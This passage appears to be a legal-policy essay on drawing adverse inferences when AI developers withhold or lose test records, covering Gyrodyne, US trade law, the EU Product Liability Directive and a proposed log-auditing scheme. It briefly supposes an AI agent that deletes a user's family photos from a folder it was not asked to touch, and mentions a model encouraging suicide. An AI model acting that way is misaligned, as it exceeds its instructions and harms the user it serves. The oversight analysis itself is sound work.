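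In *Gyrodyne Co. of America, Inc* (1970), the National Labor Relations Board declined to draw an adverse inference. The Board pointed out that the examiner had believed Gyrodyne's witnesses, that the company had produced many other documents, and that the Board's lawyers could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena. The appeals court told the Board to draw the inference, explain why it wouldn't, or get the subpoenaed records.

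Wright rejected all of these reasons. The hiring records were the best way to test what the president said, so the Board couldn't dismiss them just because it already believed him. Gyrodyne only made itself look worse by producing some documents and not others. An adverse inference lets an agency proceed without spending the time and money needed to enforce a subpoena. The inference doesn't require a subpoena, although defying one strengthens it.

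He allowed exceptions. A party that reasonably thinks its opponent has failed to prove anything may see no need to present its own best evidence. The inference is also weaker if the judge or the opponent helped keep the evidence out.

Judge Tamm disagreed with Wright and considered the inference permissive. He complained that the majority hadn't cited any decision in which a court had ordered the Board to draw it. Wright replied that juries don't have to explain themselves, but agencies must give rational reasons and either follow their own precedents or explain why not. He also cited cases that described the rule as a presumption. In his view, an agency with no good reason to reject the inference is close to being required to draw it, even though a jury could ignore it.

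Wright ordered the Board to throw out the cost-cutting defence unless Gyrodyne produced the records within 30 days. He wrote that the "only rational inference" was that the records would show the company had hired replacements.

Gyrodyne then produced the records. The union's lawyer spent several days going through them, but neither the union nor the Board's lawyers offered any evidence from them of hiring after the dismissals. The National Labor Relations Board concluded in *Gyrodyne Co. of America, Inc* (1973) that the records fully supported the president's testimony on this point. The Board never learned why the company had withheld them.

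So the inference Wright considered the only rational one would have been wrong. His 30-day offer prevented the mistake. It is a good model for dealing with a company that refuses to hand over records it still has, but it can't help when a log no longer exists.

The same appeals court kept using the rule despite this embarrassment. The D.C. Circuit (2003) cited Wright's opinion when it upheld an inference against an employer that had failed to produce a witness to testify about his own speech.

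### How much a missing record proves

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows when suspicion is reasonable. Let p be the chance that a record was damaging, before anyone knows it is missing. Let a be the chance that a damaging record goes missing, and b the chance that a harmless one does. Then:

chance that a missing record was damaging = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

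Suppose 20% of a developer's test logs are damaging, and 30% of damaging logs and 5% of harmless ones go missing. The chance that a missing log was damaging is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%. If 25% of harmless logs go missing instead, the chance falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.20), or about 23%. The strength of the inference depends on how much more often damaging logs disappear than harmless ones. If both disappear equally often, a court can't infer anything about a log's contents from its absence.

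This is why courts ask about intent. Suppose there are 1,000 logs with the first set of loss rates, and accidents destroy 4% of damaging and harmless logs alike. Staff deliberately destroy another 26% of the damaging logs and another 1% of the harmless ones, the latter perhaps because they misjudge their contents.

| How the log disappeared | Damaging logs | Harmless logs | Share that were damaging |
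|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Deliberate destruction | 52 | 8 | 87% |
| All missing logs | 60 | 40 | 60% |

A judge who knows only that a log is missing should put the chance at 60%. Proof that someone destroyed the log on purpose raises the chance to 87%, and proof that the loss was an accident returns it to the original 20%. Rule 37(e) likewise reserves the most severe penalties for deliberate destruction.

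The answer also depends on how common damaging logs were to begin with. If only 2% of logs were damaging, then at the original loss rates of 30% and 5%, there would be about an 11% chance that a missing log was damaging. A court or regulator should therefore be slow to assume that a missing log showed something rare, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon. It may still have good reason to demand a new test.

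Wright assumed that a company with helpful records would readily produce them, which means that b in the formula is close to zero. Gyrodyne showed that b can be higher. Companies may refuse to hand over harmless records out of stubbornness or to protect their employees' privacy. The same problem arises in economic models of disclosure when companies have other reasons to stay silent.

The formula also implies that any one missing log is less suspicious when a developer loses a quarter of its records than when it rarely loses any. Careless record-keeping therefore protects a company unless the law penalises carelessness directly, as US trade law does.

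### Facts available in US trade law

In trade law, dumping means selling goods abroad for less than their normal value, which is usually the price at home. When US producers complain, the Commerce Department calculates a dumping margin for the foreign exporter, and importers pay an extra duty at that rate. Commerce needs the exporter's sales records but can't easily force a foreign company to hand them over. So it fills gaps using a two-step rule in the U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available*.

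1. If necessary information is missing, late, withheld or impossible to verify, Commerce must use "the facts otherwise available". It doesn't matter why the information is missing.
2. If the company also failed to cooperate "by not acting to the best of its ability", Commerce may choose facts that are bad for the company. It can take them from the US producers' complaint, earlier decisions or anything else on the record.

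Suppose an exporter reports 11 months of sales with an average margin of 10% and leaves out December. If Commerce finds that the exporter did its best, it might assume 10% for December too, which would keep the margin for the year at 10%. If the exporter didn't cooperate, Commerce might use a figure of 40% from the complaint. With equal sales each month, the margin for the year would rise to 12.5%.

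Judge Linn (2003), in *Nippon Steel Corporation v. United States*, explained how hard a company has to try. Nippon Steel sold some of its steel by estimated weight, and Commerce asked for a factor to convert this to actual weight. The company first said Commerce didn't need one, then said the factor couldn't be calculated. In February 1999 Commerce gave the affected sales the highest margin it had calculated. Three days later Nippon Steel submitted a conversion factor, and later blamed the delay on a misunderstanding by its staff. Commerce rejected the late figure.

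A lower court ruled that Commerce had to show more than a simple mistake. Linn's court disagreed and held that acting to the best of one's ability means making the maximum effort. Companies don't have to be perfect, but the law does not excuse "inattentiveness, carelessness, or inadequate record keeping". Commerce must show that a reasonable importer would have known it had to keep the information. It must also show that this company either didn't keep the information or didn't search hard enough for it, but it doesn't have to prove intent.

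Commerce can therefore draw an adverse inference against a company that loses data through carelessness, whereas a federal court applying Rule 37(e) could not. Poor record-keeping is also no excuse under Linn's standard, because failing to keep proper records counts as a failure to cooperate.

Commerce officials normally check a company's answers by visiting it during the investigation and comparing the total sales it reported with its audited accounts. They also pick invoices from the company's files and check that it reported those sales, which is how financial auditors look for omissions. If the company can't support its figures, Commerce can treat them as missing and fill the gap itself.

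An adverse inference is meant to keep a company from doing better by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating, according to a passage quoted by the U.S. Court of International Trade. Suppose exporters' true dumping margins are spread evenly from 0 to 60%. If the Commerce Department assigned the average, 30%, to every exporter that withheld its data, those with higher margins would gain by withholding it. No exporter would gain if the department assigned 60% instead.

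Amendments in 2015 went further by allowing Commerce to apply the highest available rate if the circumstances justify it. Commerce doesn't have to estimate what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated, or show that the rate reflects the company's "commercial reality". Since Commerce need not believe that the missing data were probably that bad, the rate works more like a penalty than an inference. This is defensible when an agency has few other ways to get an answer, but any mistake about who cooperated then does more harm.

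Exporters have complained that Commerce punishes them for not supplying data they couldn't get. In a case on British stainless steel bar, Commerce faulted Firth Rixson for not providing the costs of an affiliate that had been broken up three months before the US producers filed their complaint. The resulting margin was 125.77%, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Firth Rixson Special Steels Ltd. v. United States* (2003). At that rate, an importer would owe about $1.26 million in duty on $1 million of steel. Firth Rixson challenged the decision.

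Nippon Steel was back in court two decades after Linn's ruling. Commerce had drawn an adverse inference because the company didn't submit sales data from some of its US affiliates. Trade Law Daily's *Commerce Failed to Show Exporter Didn't Act to Best of Ability* (2024) reports that a judge sent the decision back in October 2024 because Commerce had not properly considered the limits that Japanese law placed on collecting the data. Commerce had begun the review in December 2019, and the U.S. Court of International Trade was still dealing with the dispute in 2026. This case shows that an adverse inference doesn't always save time, though two disputes are too few to show how often Commerce goes too far.

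### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union is about to introduce a presumption that goes further than the American inference. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Articles 9 and 10 deal with evidence that the manufacturer holds.

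Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to tidy one folder on her home computer, and it deletes her family photographs from another. She sues the developer and shows the court her instructions and the empty folder. If she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". That might include the 15 tests of whether the model exceeds its instructions. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

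If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 of the directive requires the court to presume that the product was defective. An American adverse inference would normally establish only that the missing evidence was unfavourable, and the claimant would still have to argue that this shows a defect. The directive also doesn't require the claimant to prove intent or even negligence.

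She must still prove that she suffered damage. The court will presume that the defect caused it if the damage is typical of that kind of defect, as deleted files would be for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

The developer can rebut either presumption. The directive's articles don't set a standard for the rebuttal, so it may depend on national rules of evidence. In some countries the developer may only have to raise serious doubt, while in others it may have to prove that the product was safe, which would shift the burden of persuasion.

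Article 10 also helps claimants even when the developer has disclosed everything. If a case is so technical that proving a defect or causal link would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, again subject to rebuttal. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use or breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

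The law firm CMS says the presumption that follows a failure to disclose departs from current law, and expects it to put more pressure on manufacturers. It suggests that manufacturers may be tempted to hand over huge amounts of material. A claimant may get little use from a million pages of test logs, so Article 9 lets courts require evidence in an accessible and understandable form. CMS notes that a manufacturer may therefore have to help a claimant build a case against it.

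If the developer hands over 12 of the 15 tests and calls them the full set, it has failed to disclose relevant evidence, but the claimant has to discover this before she can ask the court to apply the presumption. Article 9 may also not cover deleted logs, because a log that the developer erased a year before the lawsuit is arguably no longer at its disposal. The claimant would then depend on national rules on destroyed evidence.

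### Which AI products and claims the directive covers

The directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Models already on the market by then remain under the older rules. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, as the directive did until it was corrected in May 2026.

The directive works through national laws, which member states have two years to pass, according to Stone, Zogby and Castro in *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive*. Countries generally can't make their rules stricter or weaker than the directive's. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

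The directive counts software as a product, and its preamble gives AI systems as an example. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a model is therefore exempt, but a company that supplies an open model as part of its business may not be.

Only harm to individuals counts. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. The woman with the deleted photographs could sue, unlike the retailer with the deleted stock records.

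In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped some of the people this directive leaves out. It covered fault-based claims, including claims by businesses. It would have let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a company that disobeyed had breached its duty of care. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business in the retailer's position therefore still depends on its contract and national law.

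## Whether these court rules would work in AI oversight

A judge can hold a missing record against an AI developer only if somebody has sued. Most unpublished tests never lead to a lawsuit, because they injure nobody or because the victims don't know whom to blame. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that injury lawsuits should have an important but secondary role in governing frontier AI. They note that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and that a claim can take years or decades to reach judgment. If they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation to lawsuits. So it matters whether regulators and outside assessors could use the courts' rules on missing evidence themselves.

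### The argument for borrowing the rules

The argument has five premises:

1. The developer alone holds the record.
2. Keeping the record costs little compared with its value.
3. Unfavourable records are more likely to go missing than favourable ones.
4. An overseer can see that something is missing.
5. The consequence of a gap outweighs what the developer gains by hiding the record.

An overseer may count an unexplained gap in the records against the developer if five conditions hold. Blaming the developer is fair only if it controlled the missing record and could easily have kept it. The gap is evidence only if someone can spot it and if bad records disappear more often than good ones. The rule will change developers' behaviour only if they gain nothing by hiding records.

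The closest proposal for AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states. It would make developers keep records, including test results, logs of the model's behaviour and incident reports, for at least six years after they deploy or release a model. If a developer failed to produce the records for the relevant period, a court could draw an adverse inference about any question those records bear on, such as whether the developer tested the model adequately. The court would not have to find that the developer meant to hide anything.

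The bill applies only when someone sues over harm. It requires records "sufficient to establish" how the developer tested and controlled the model, which may not include records of every test. It might also conflict with Rule 37(e) in federal court, where a judge needs proof of intent before telling a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable.

Other proposals shift the burden of proof on narrower questions. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) would require a developer to prove that its model's training data is clean if a claimant shows that a court has already condemned an earlier source and that the model mainly derives from it. *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025) would let courts presume a malfunction when an advanced, opaque system makes consequential decisions about people, unless the other side rebuts it. Neither proposal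 addresses system cards that leave out tests.

### Who holds the record and what it costs to keep

The model bill calls developers' access to their evaluation results and training data "functionally exclusive". Cen and colleagues add that a developer may update or withdraw a model before anyone else can examine the version that caused the problem.

But developers don't hold all the evidence. Testing contractors keep their own logs, cloud providers keep billing records, and victims sometimes have the best evidence. Hugging Face's security team detected the July 2026 attack independently, according to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment Configuration and Evidence* (2026). An overseer should look for other copies before blaming the developer for a gap, as a federal judge must. The rule would still cover most internal tests, since a developer can require outside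 testers by contract to keep their logs too.

Test logs are cheap to store. A million test runs with 10 megabytes of text each would fill 10 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $200 a month, or about $14,000 over the bill's six years. Securing and searching the logs would cost more, but probably not much compared with training a frontier model.

Other records are more expensive to keep, and keeping them can affect people's rights. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended that manufacturers build logging into a technology where its benefits justify the expense and the effect on other people's rights. It thought a self-driving car should keep logs, because crashes are common and serious and the equipment would add little to the car's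 price, but a talking doll should not, because it would have to record children's conversations. By the same reasoning, AI developers should keep logs of their own tests for years, but not of every conversation with a user.

### Whether a gap means anything

The usual objection to drawing conclusions from a missing record is that records disappear for innocent reasons. AI tools create a great deal of information that the lawyers Ramsden and Loring (2026) call "built to disappear" in *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*. If a developer's systems routinely delete good and bad results alike, a missing result is not evidence about the model.

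A duty to keep records would reduce innocent losses, so a missing record would be more likely to be damaging. In the earlier example of a developer that loses a quarter of its harmless logs, a missing log has a 23% chance of being damaging. If better record-keeping cuts those losses to 1% but dishonest staff delete as many damaging logs as before, the chance rises to 88%. It would therefore be unfair to apply the rule to records that developers lost before they had a clear duty to keep them.

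In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies' secrecy about safety measures and testing makes it hard to check safety claims or decide who is liable for harm. They propose a duty to document safety work, under which missing documentation or plans can themselves be a breach of the duty of care. The developer would then be at fault for failing to keep the log, whatever the log contained. This is fairer than presuming the worst about a lost result, but it gives a regulator less information, and the regulator still needs to know how the test went to decide whether a model is safe to release.

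The premise that an overseer can see the gap is the weakest of the five. In one of the Expert Group's examples, two self-driving cars collide at a point where they would normally have exchanged signals about which goes first. One owner refuses to hand over her car's log. The court would presume that her car told the other to go first and then went anyway, unless she rebutted this. The court knows the log should exist because there was a crash, but an overseer has no comparable sign that an unpublished test took place.

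Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs shows that a company can keep a large record of its tests and search it for incidents. But the total came from Anthropic, and outsiders had nothing to compare it with. An overseer needs the right to see a count that the testing team can't edit, such as one from the job scheduler. Otherwise, the overseer could apply the rule only to gaps found by chance.

### Starting from the malfunction instead

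When an AI model hurts someone, the victim can see the harm even without access to the test records. To win a negligence case, the victim normally has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposes letting juries infer this failure from the malfunction alone if the model did something egregious, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide.

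The idea resembles the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that doesn't ordinarily happen without it. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction as either an act by the model that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or a violation of a clear expectation of safety. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. Ramakrishnan also discusses a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

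One argument for this change is that victims struggle to find experts. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access. A victim might obtain all the test logs and still find nobody qualified and willing to explain them to a jury.

A victim who can win without proving carelessness has less reason to search the developer's files, so the public may learn less. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make a victim with a strong claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Victims would also keep investigating, because evidence of bad conduct can increase their damages. In the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenage ChatGPT user, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the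 model had passed, citing its public safety scorecard.

That dispute depends partly on which tests OpenAI ran, so the lawyers have good reason to ask for all of them. But Ramakrishnan's rule would do nothing about an unpublished test on a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

### When hiding a result pays

Let G be what a developer gains by hiding a bad result, for instance by avoiding a delay to its release. Let q be the chance that an overseer discovers the omission and punishes it, and F the fine. A developer that cares only about money will be deterred if:

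q × F > G

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If hiding a result is worth $2 million to a developer, that fine can't deter it even if the overseer is certain to find out. The gain could easily be that large, because a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in almost $10 million a week, so even a short delay could be expensive.

The overseer can improve the odds by also taking away the gain, for example by requiring the safeguards that a bad result would have triggered. A developer that is caught then loses F and gets no benefit, while one that escapes keeps G. The condition becomes:

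q × F > (1 − q) × G

| Chance of being caught | Largest gain that a $1 million fine offsets if the developer keeps the gain | The same if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $111,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 90% | $900,000 | $9 million |

Taking away what a developer gains by hiding a result makes little difference when the overseer rarely catches anyone, but a large difference when it usually does. It still isn't enough without a fine, because if a developer that is caught is treated no worse than an honest one, it has nothing to lose by hiding the result.

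Punishing honest developers by mistake also weakens deterrence. Suppose the overseer fines 50% of developers that hide a result and 20% of those that don't. Hiding a result then raises the chance of a fine by only 30 percentage points. If developers keep the gain from hiding a result even when fined, the fine has to be more than 3.3 times the gain to deter them, compared with twice the gain if no honest developers were fined. Letting developers explain a gap therefore makes the rule more effective as well as fairer, provided that few dishonest ones escape a fine by giving a false explanation.

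A court might count each omitted test as a separate violation of SB 53, in which case omitting three tests could bring fines of up to $3 million. But the law doesn't require developers to publish every test, so many omissions would not be violations. Bad publicity may deter developers more than fines. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that a lawsuit's damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it might have to pay.

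### One developer under a full scheme

Between them, courts, auditors and trade officials already use every part of a possible scheme, though nobody seems to have proposed combining the parts for AI tests. The example of the hypothetical developer with 40 tests shows how the parts might work together.

The developer's duty to preserve records begins when training begins, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. Its testing software logs every run automatically, and the developer keeps the logs for six years. Each week it sends a hash of the logs to the overseer, so that it can't rewrite old entries unnoticed.

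When the developer releases the model, an executive signs a statement that the developer ran 37 tests. The statement lists them all, identifies the 12 in the system card and explains why the developer withheld the other 25. In fact, the developer ran 40.

An assessor then takes a random sample from the job scheduler, which recorded 5,000 test runs, or 125 for each test. The three unlisted tests account for 375 of these, or 7.5%. If the assessor opens 60 runs and checks which test each belongs to, there is about a 99% chance of finding at least one from an unlisted test. If the developer had instead listed every test but left out five runs, a sample of 60 would have only a 6% chance of including one of them. Software could compare the two lists in full, but someone would still have to open a sample in case the developer had mislabelled its runs.

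The assessor finds the three tests, and the developer has 30 days to explain.

| Unlisted test | Explanation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | A storage failure destroyed the logs, and the cloud provider confirms it | The developer repeats the test |
| Persuasion | Another office ran it and forgot to report it; the logs survive | The developer corrects its statement, and the overseer publishes a finding that it was incomplete |
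| Planning a biological attack | An employee deleted the logs two days after the test, and nobody will say why | The overseer publishes a finding, fines the developer and treats the model as able to help with such an attack |

An overseer can treat a model as dangerous without believing that it is. Dangerous results may be rare, so even after a suspicious deletion, there might be only a modest chance that the model did well on a test of whether it could help with a biological attack. That chance can still justify extra safeguards. In its published finding, the overseer should state only that the developer deleted the logs and gave no good reason, because a claim that the model could help with an attack might well be false.

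The developer can end this treatment by letting the assessor repeat the test on a saved copy of the model. Most lawsuits concern events that can't be repeated, but an assessor can often rerun a deleted test within days, so the overseer may not need to presume anything for long. Incidents are harder to reproduce because a model may behave differently the next time, and the people and systems it affected will have changed.

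Someone other than the assessor should decide whether an explanation is good enough, so that the same person doesn't both find the gap and judge it. The developer should be able to appeal the decision.

### Fewer tests and thinner records

Developers might respond to such rules by testing less. Ramakrishnan warns of this effect from liability in general. A company that tests its product creates evidence that the product can cause harm and that the company knew, which may expose it to punitive damages as well as compensation. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same incentive to avoid testing, but regulators push them to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because there is no comparable regulator and because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

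Safety logs can also increase a developer's legal exposure. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a company with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them, just as courts once expected tugboat operators to use radios to get weather warnings. This is a sensible rule about care, but a cautious lawyer might conclude that the company should keep fewer logs.

How a developer releases a model can also reduce the evidence. The developer can log what users do if they reach the model through its own servers, but if it publishes the weights for download, a victim may never be able to prove which model an attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can therefore reward developers for publishing weights, the riskier kind of release.

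The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it harder for developers to benefit from not knowing about a defect. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard is objective, so a developer that skipped an obvious test can't use its own ignorance as a defense.

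Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could make developers pay extra damages for injuring someone if they had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. Legislators could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. But Ramakrishnan doubts these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before any harm occurs, with independent parties checking their work. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2024 that such regulation might be premature, but now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

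The scheme could use the same idea by treating an untested model like one whose developer deleted a test result. Suppose extra safeguards cost $5 million, and a developer thinks its model has a 70% chance of a result good enough to avoid them. Testing would save the developer $3.5 million on average, so it would test unless the test cost more than that. But an overseer can apply this rule only to dangers it has thought to list, so the developer would still have a reason not to look for others.

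### Lawyers and document dumps

A developer could ask its lawyers to commission the riskiest tests and then claim the results are privileged. US law limits this tactic. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A company can also lose the separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit if it would have produced much the same material anyway. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had helped commission it.

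Routine tests before a release would be hard to protect as privileged, though tests that lawyers order after an accident have a stronger claim. The scheme could let a developer keep its lawyers' analysis secret but still require it to list every run, including those its lawyers requested. The overseer would then know how many results the developer was withholding as privileged, and could repeat those tests itself.

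A developer might also hand over far too many records, which is a familiar way to obstruct an opponent. Cen and colleagues call this "document dumping". A numbered list of runs would help, because the assessor could choose entries from it and ask for only those records. If the developer couldn't find the records for a run it had listed, the overseer could treat that run as missing.

### Privacy and security

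The court order to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, showed how a duty to keep evidence can harm people uninvolved in a dispute. *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation*, by Kadous, Colley and Becker, describes the debate over whether the judge went too far or merely filled a gap left by legislators.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill could cause a similar problem. It covers "telemetry and logs of model behavior", which might include conversations with users, even ones they have deleted. Limiting oversight to the developer's own tests would avoid most of the problem, since staff, contractors or software write most test prompts. For incidents that involve users, the developer could keep only the related conversations and remove names where possible.

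Test logs can be dangerous because they may contain working cyberattacks or a model's best answers about biological weapons, and an archive of them would attract thieves. The overseer can avoid creating a second archive by keeping only the hashes and sending an assessor to read the logs on the developer's premises. The developer would still have to guard material for six years that it might have preferred to delete, so the overseer could let it destroy the most dangerous text early, once an assessor has recorded the result.

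### Constitutional limits in the United States

Developers could argue that a duty to disclose test results violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. US courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses state uncontroversial facts about what they sell, but less so of rules that demand opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required online companies to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material.

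A developer's statement that it ran 40 tests, with a list of scores, is closer to plain fact than a statement that its model poses a catastrophic risk. The developer could object to signing the second statement because it is closer to opinion. The scheme would be safer in court if it required counts and results and left the overseer to write the conclusions. A regulator that publishes a finding that a developer's list was incomplete is speaking for itself. The scheme could still fail, because a court could decide that some AI test results are more controversial than, say, the ingredients of a food.

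Inspections raise a Fourth Amendment problem. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because a hotel had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it faced punishment for refusing. An AI overseer that demanded test logs would probably have to offer developers such a review. A quick review would do little harm if the developer had already sent hashes of its logs, since the overseer could detect any later change to the logs.

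### Agencies without a judge's powers

A judge can punish a party that defies an order, but a US agency that issues a subpoena usually has to ask a court to enforce it. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the accused had a right to a jury. A federal AI agency might therefore also have to go to court to collect a fine for deliberately hiding a test. The ruling doesn't directly bind state agencies.

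An adverse inference can help an agency avoid a dispute over documents, but only if the agency controls something the other party wants, as the Commerce Department does when it sets the duty on imported steel. An AI regulator with the power to block a model's release or require safeguards could treat a model with missing tests as dangerous and use that power. Without it, the regulator could only state its conclusion in a report.

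California's regulators have no general power to approve models before release. They could try to rely on a developer's own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. If a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that can help with a biological attack, a rule that treated a model as having that ability would trigger those safeguards. SB 53 contains no such rule, so the legislature would have to add one. Even then, the developer could weaken the promise for future models by changing its framework.
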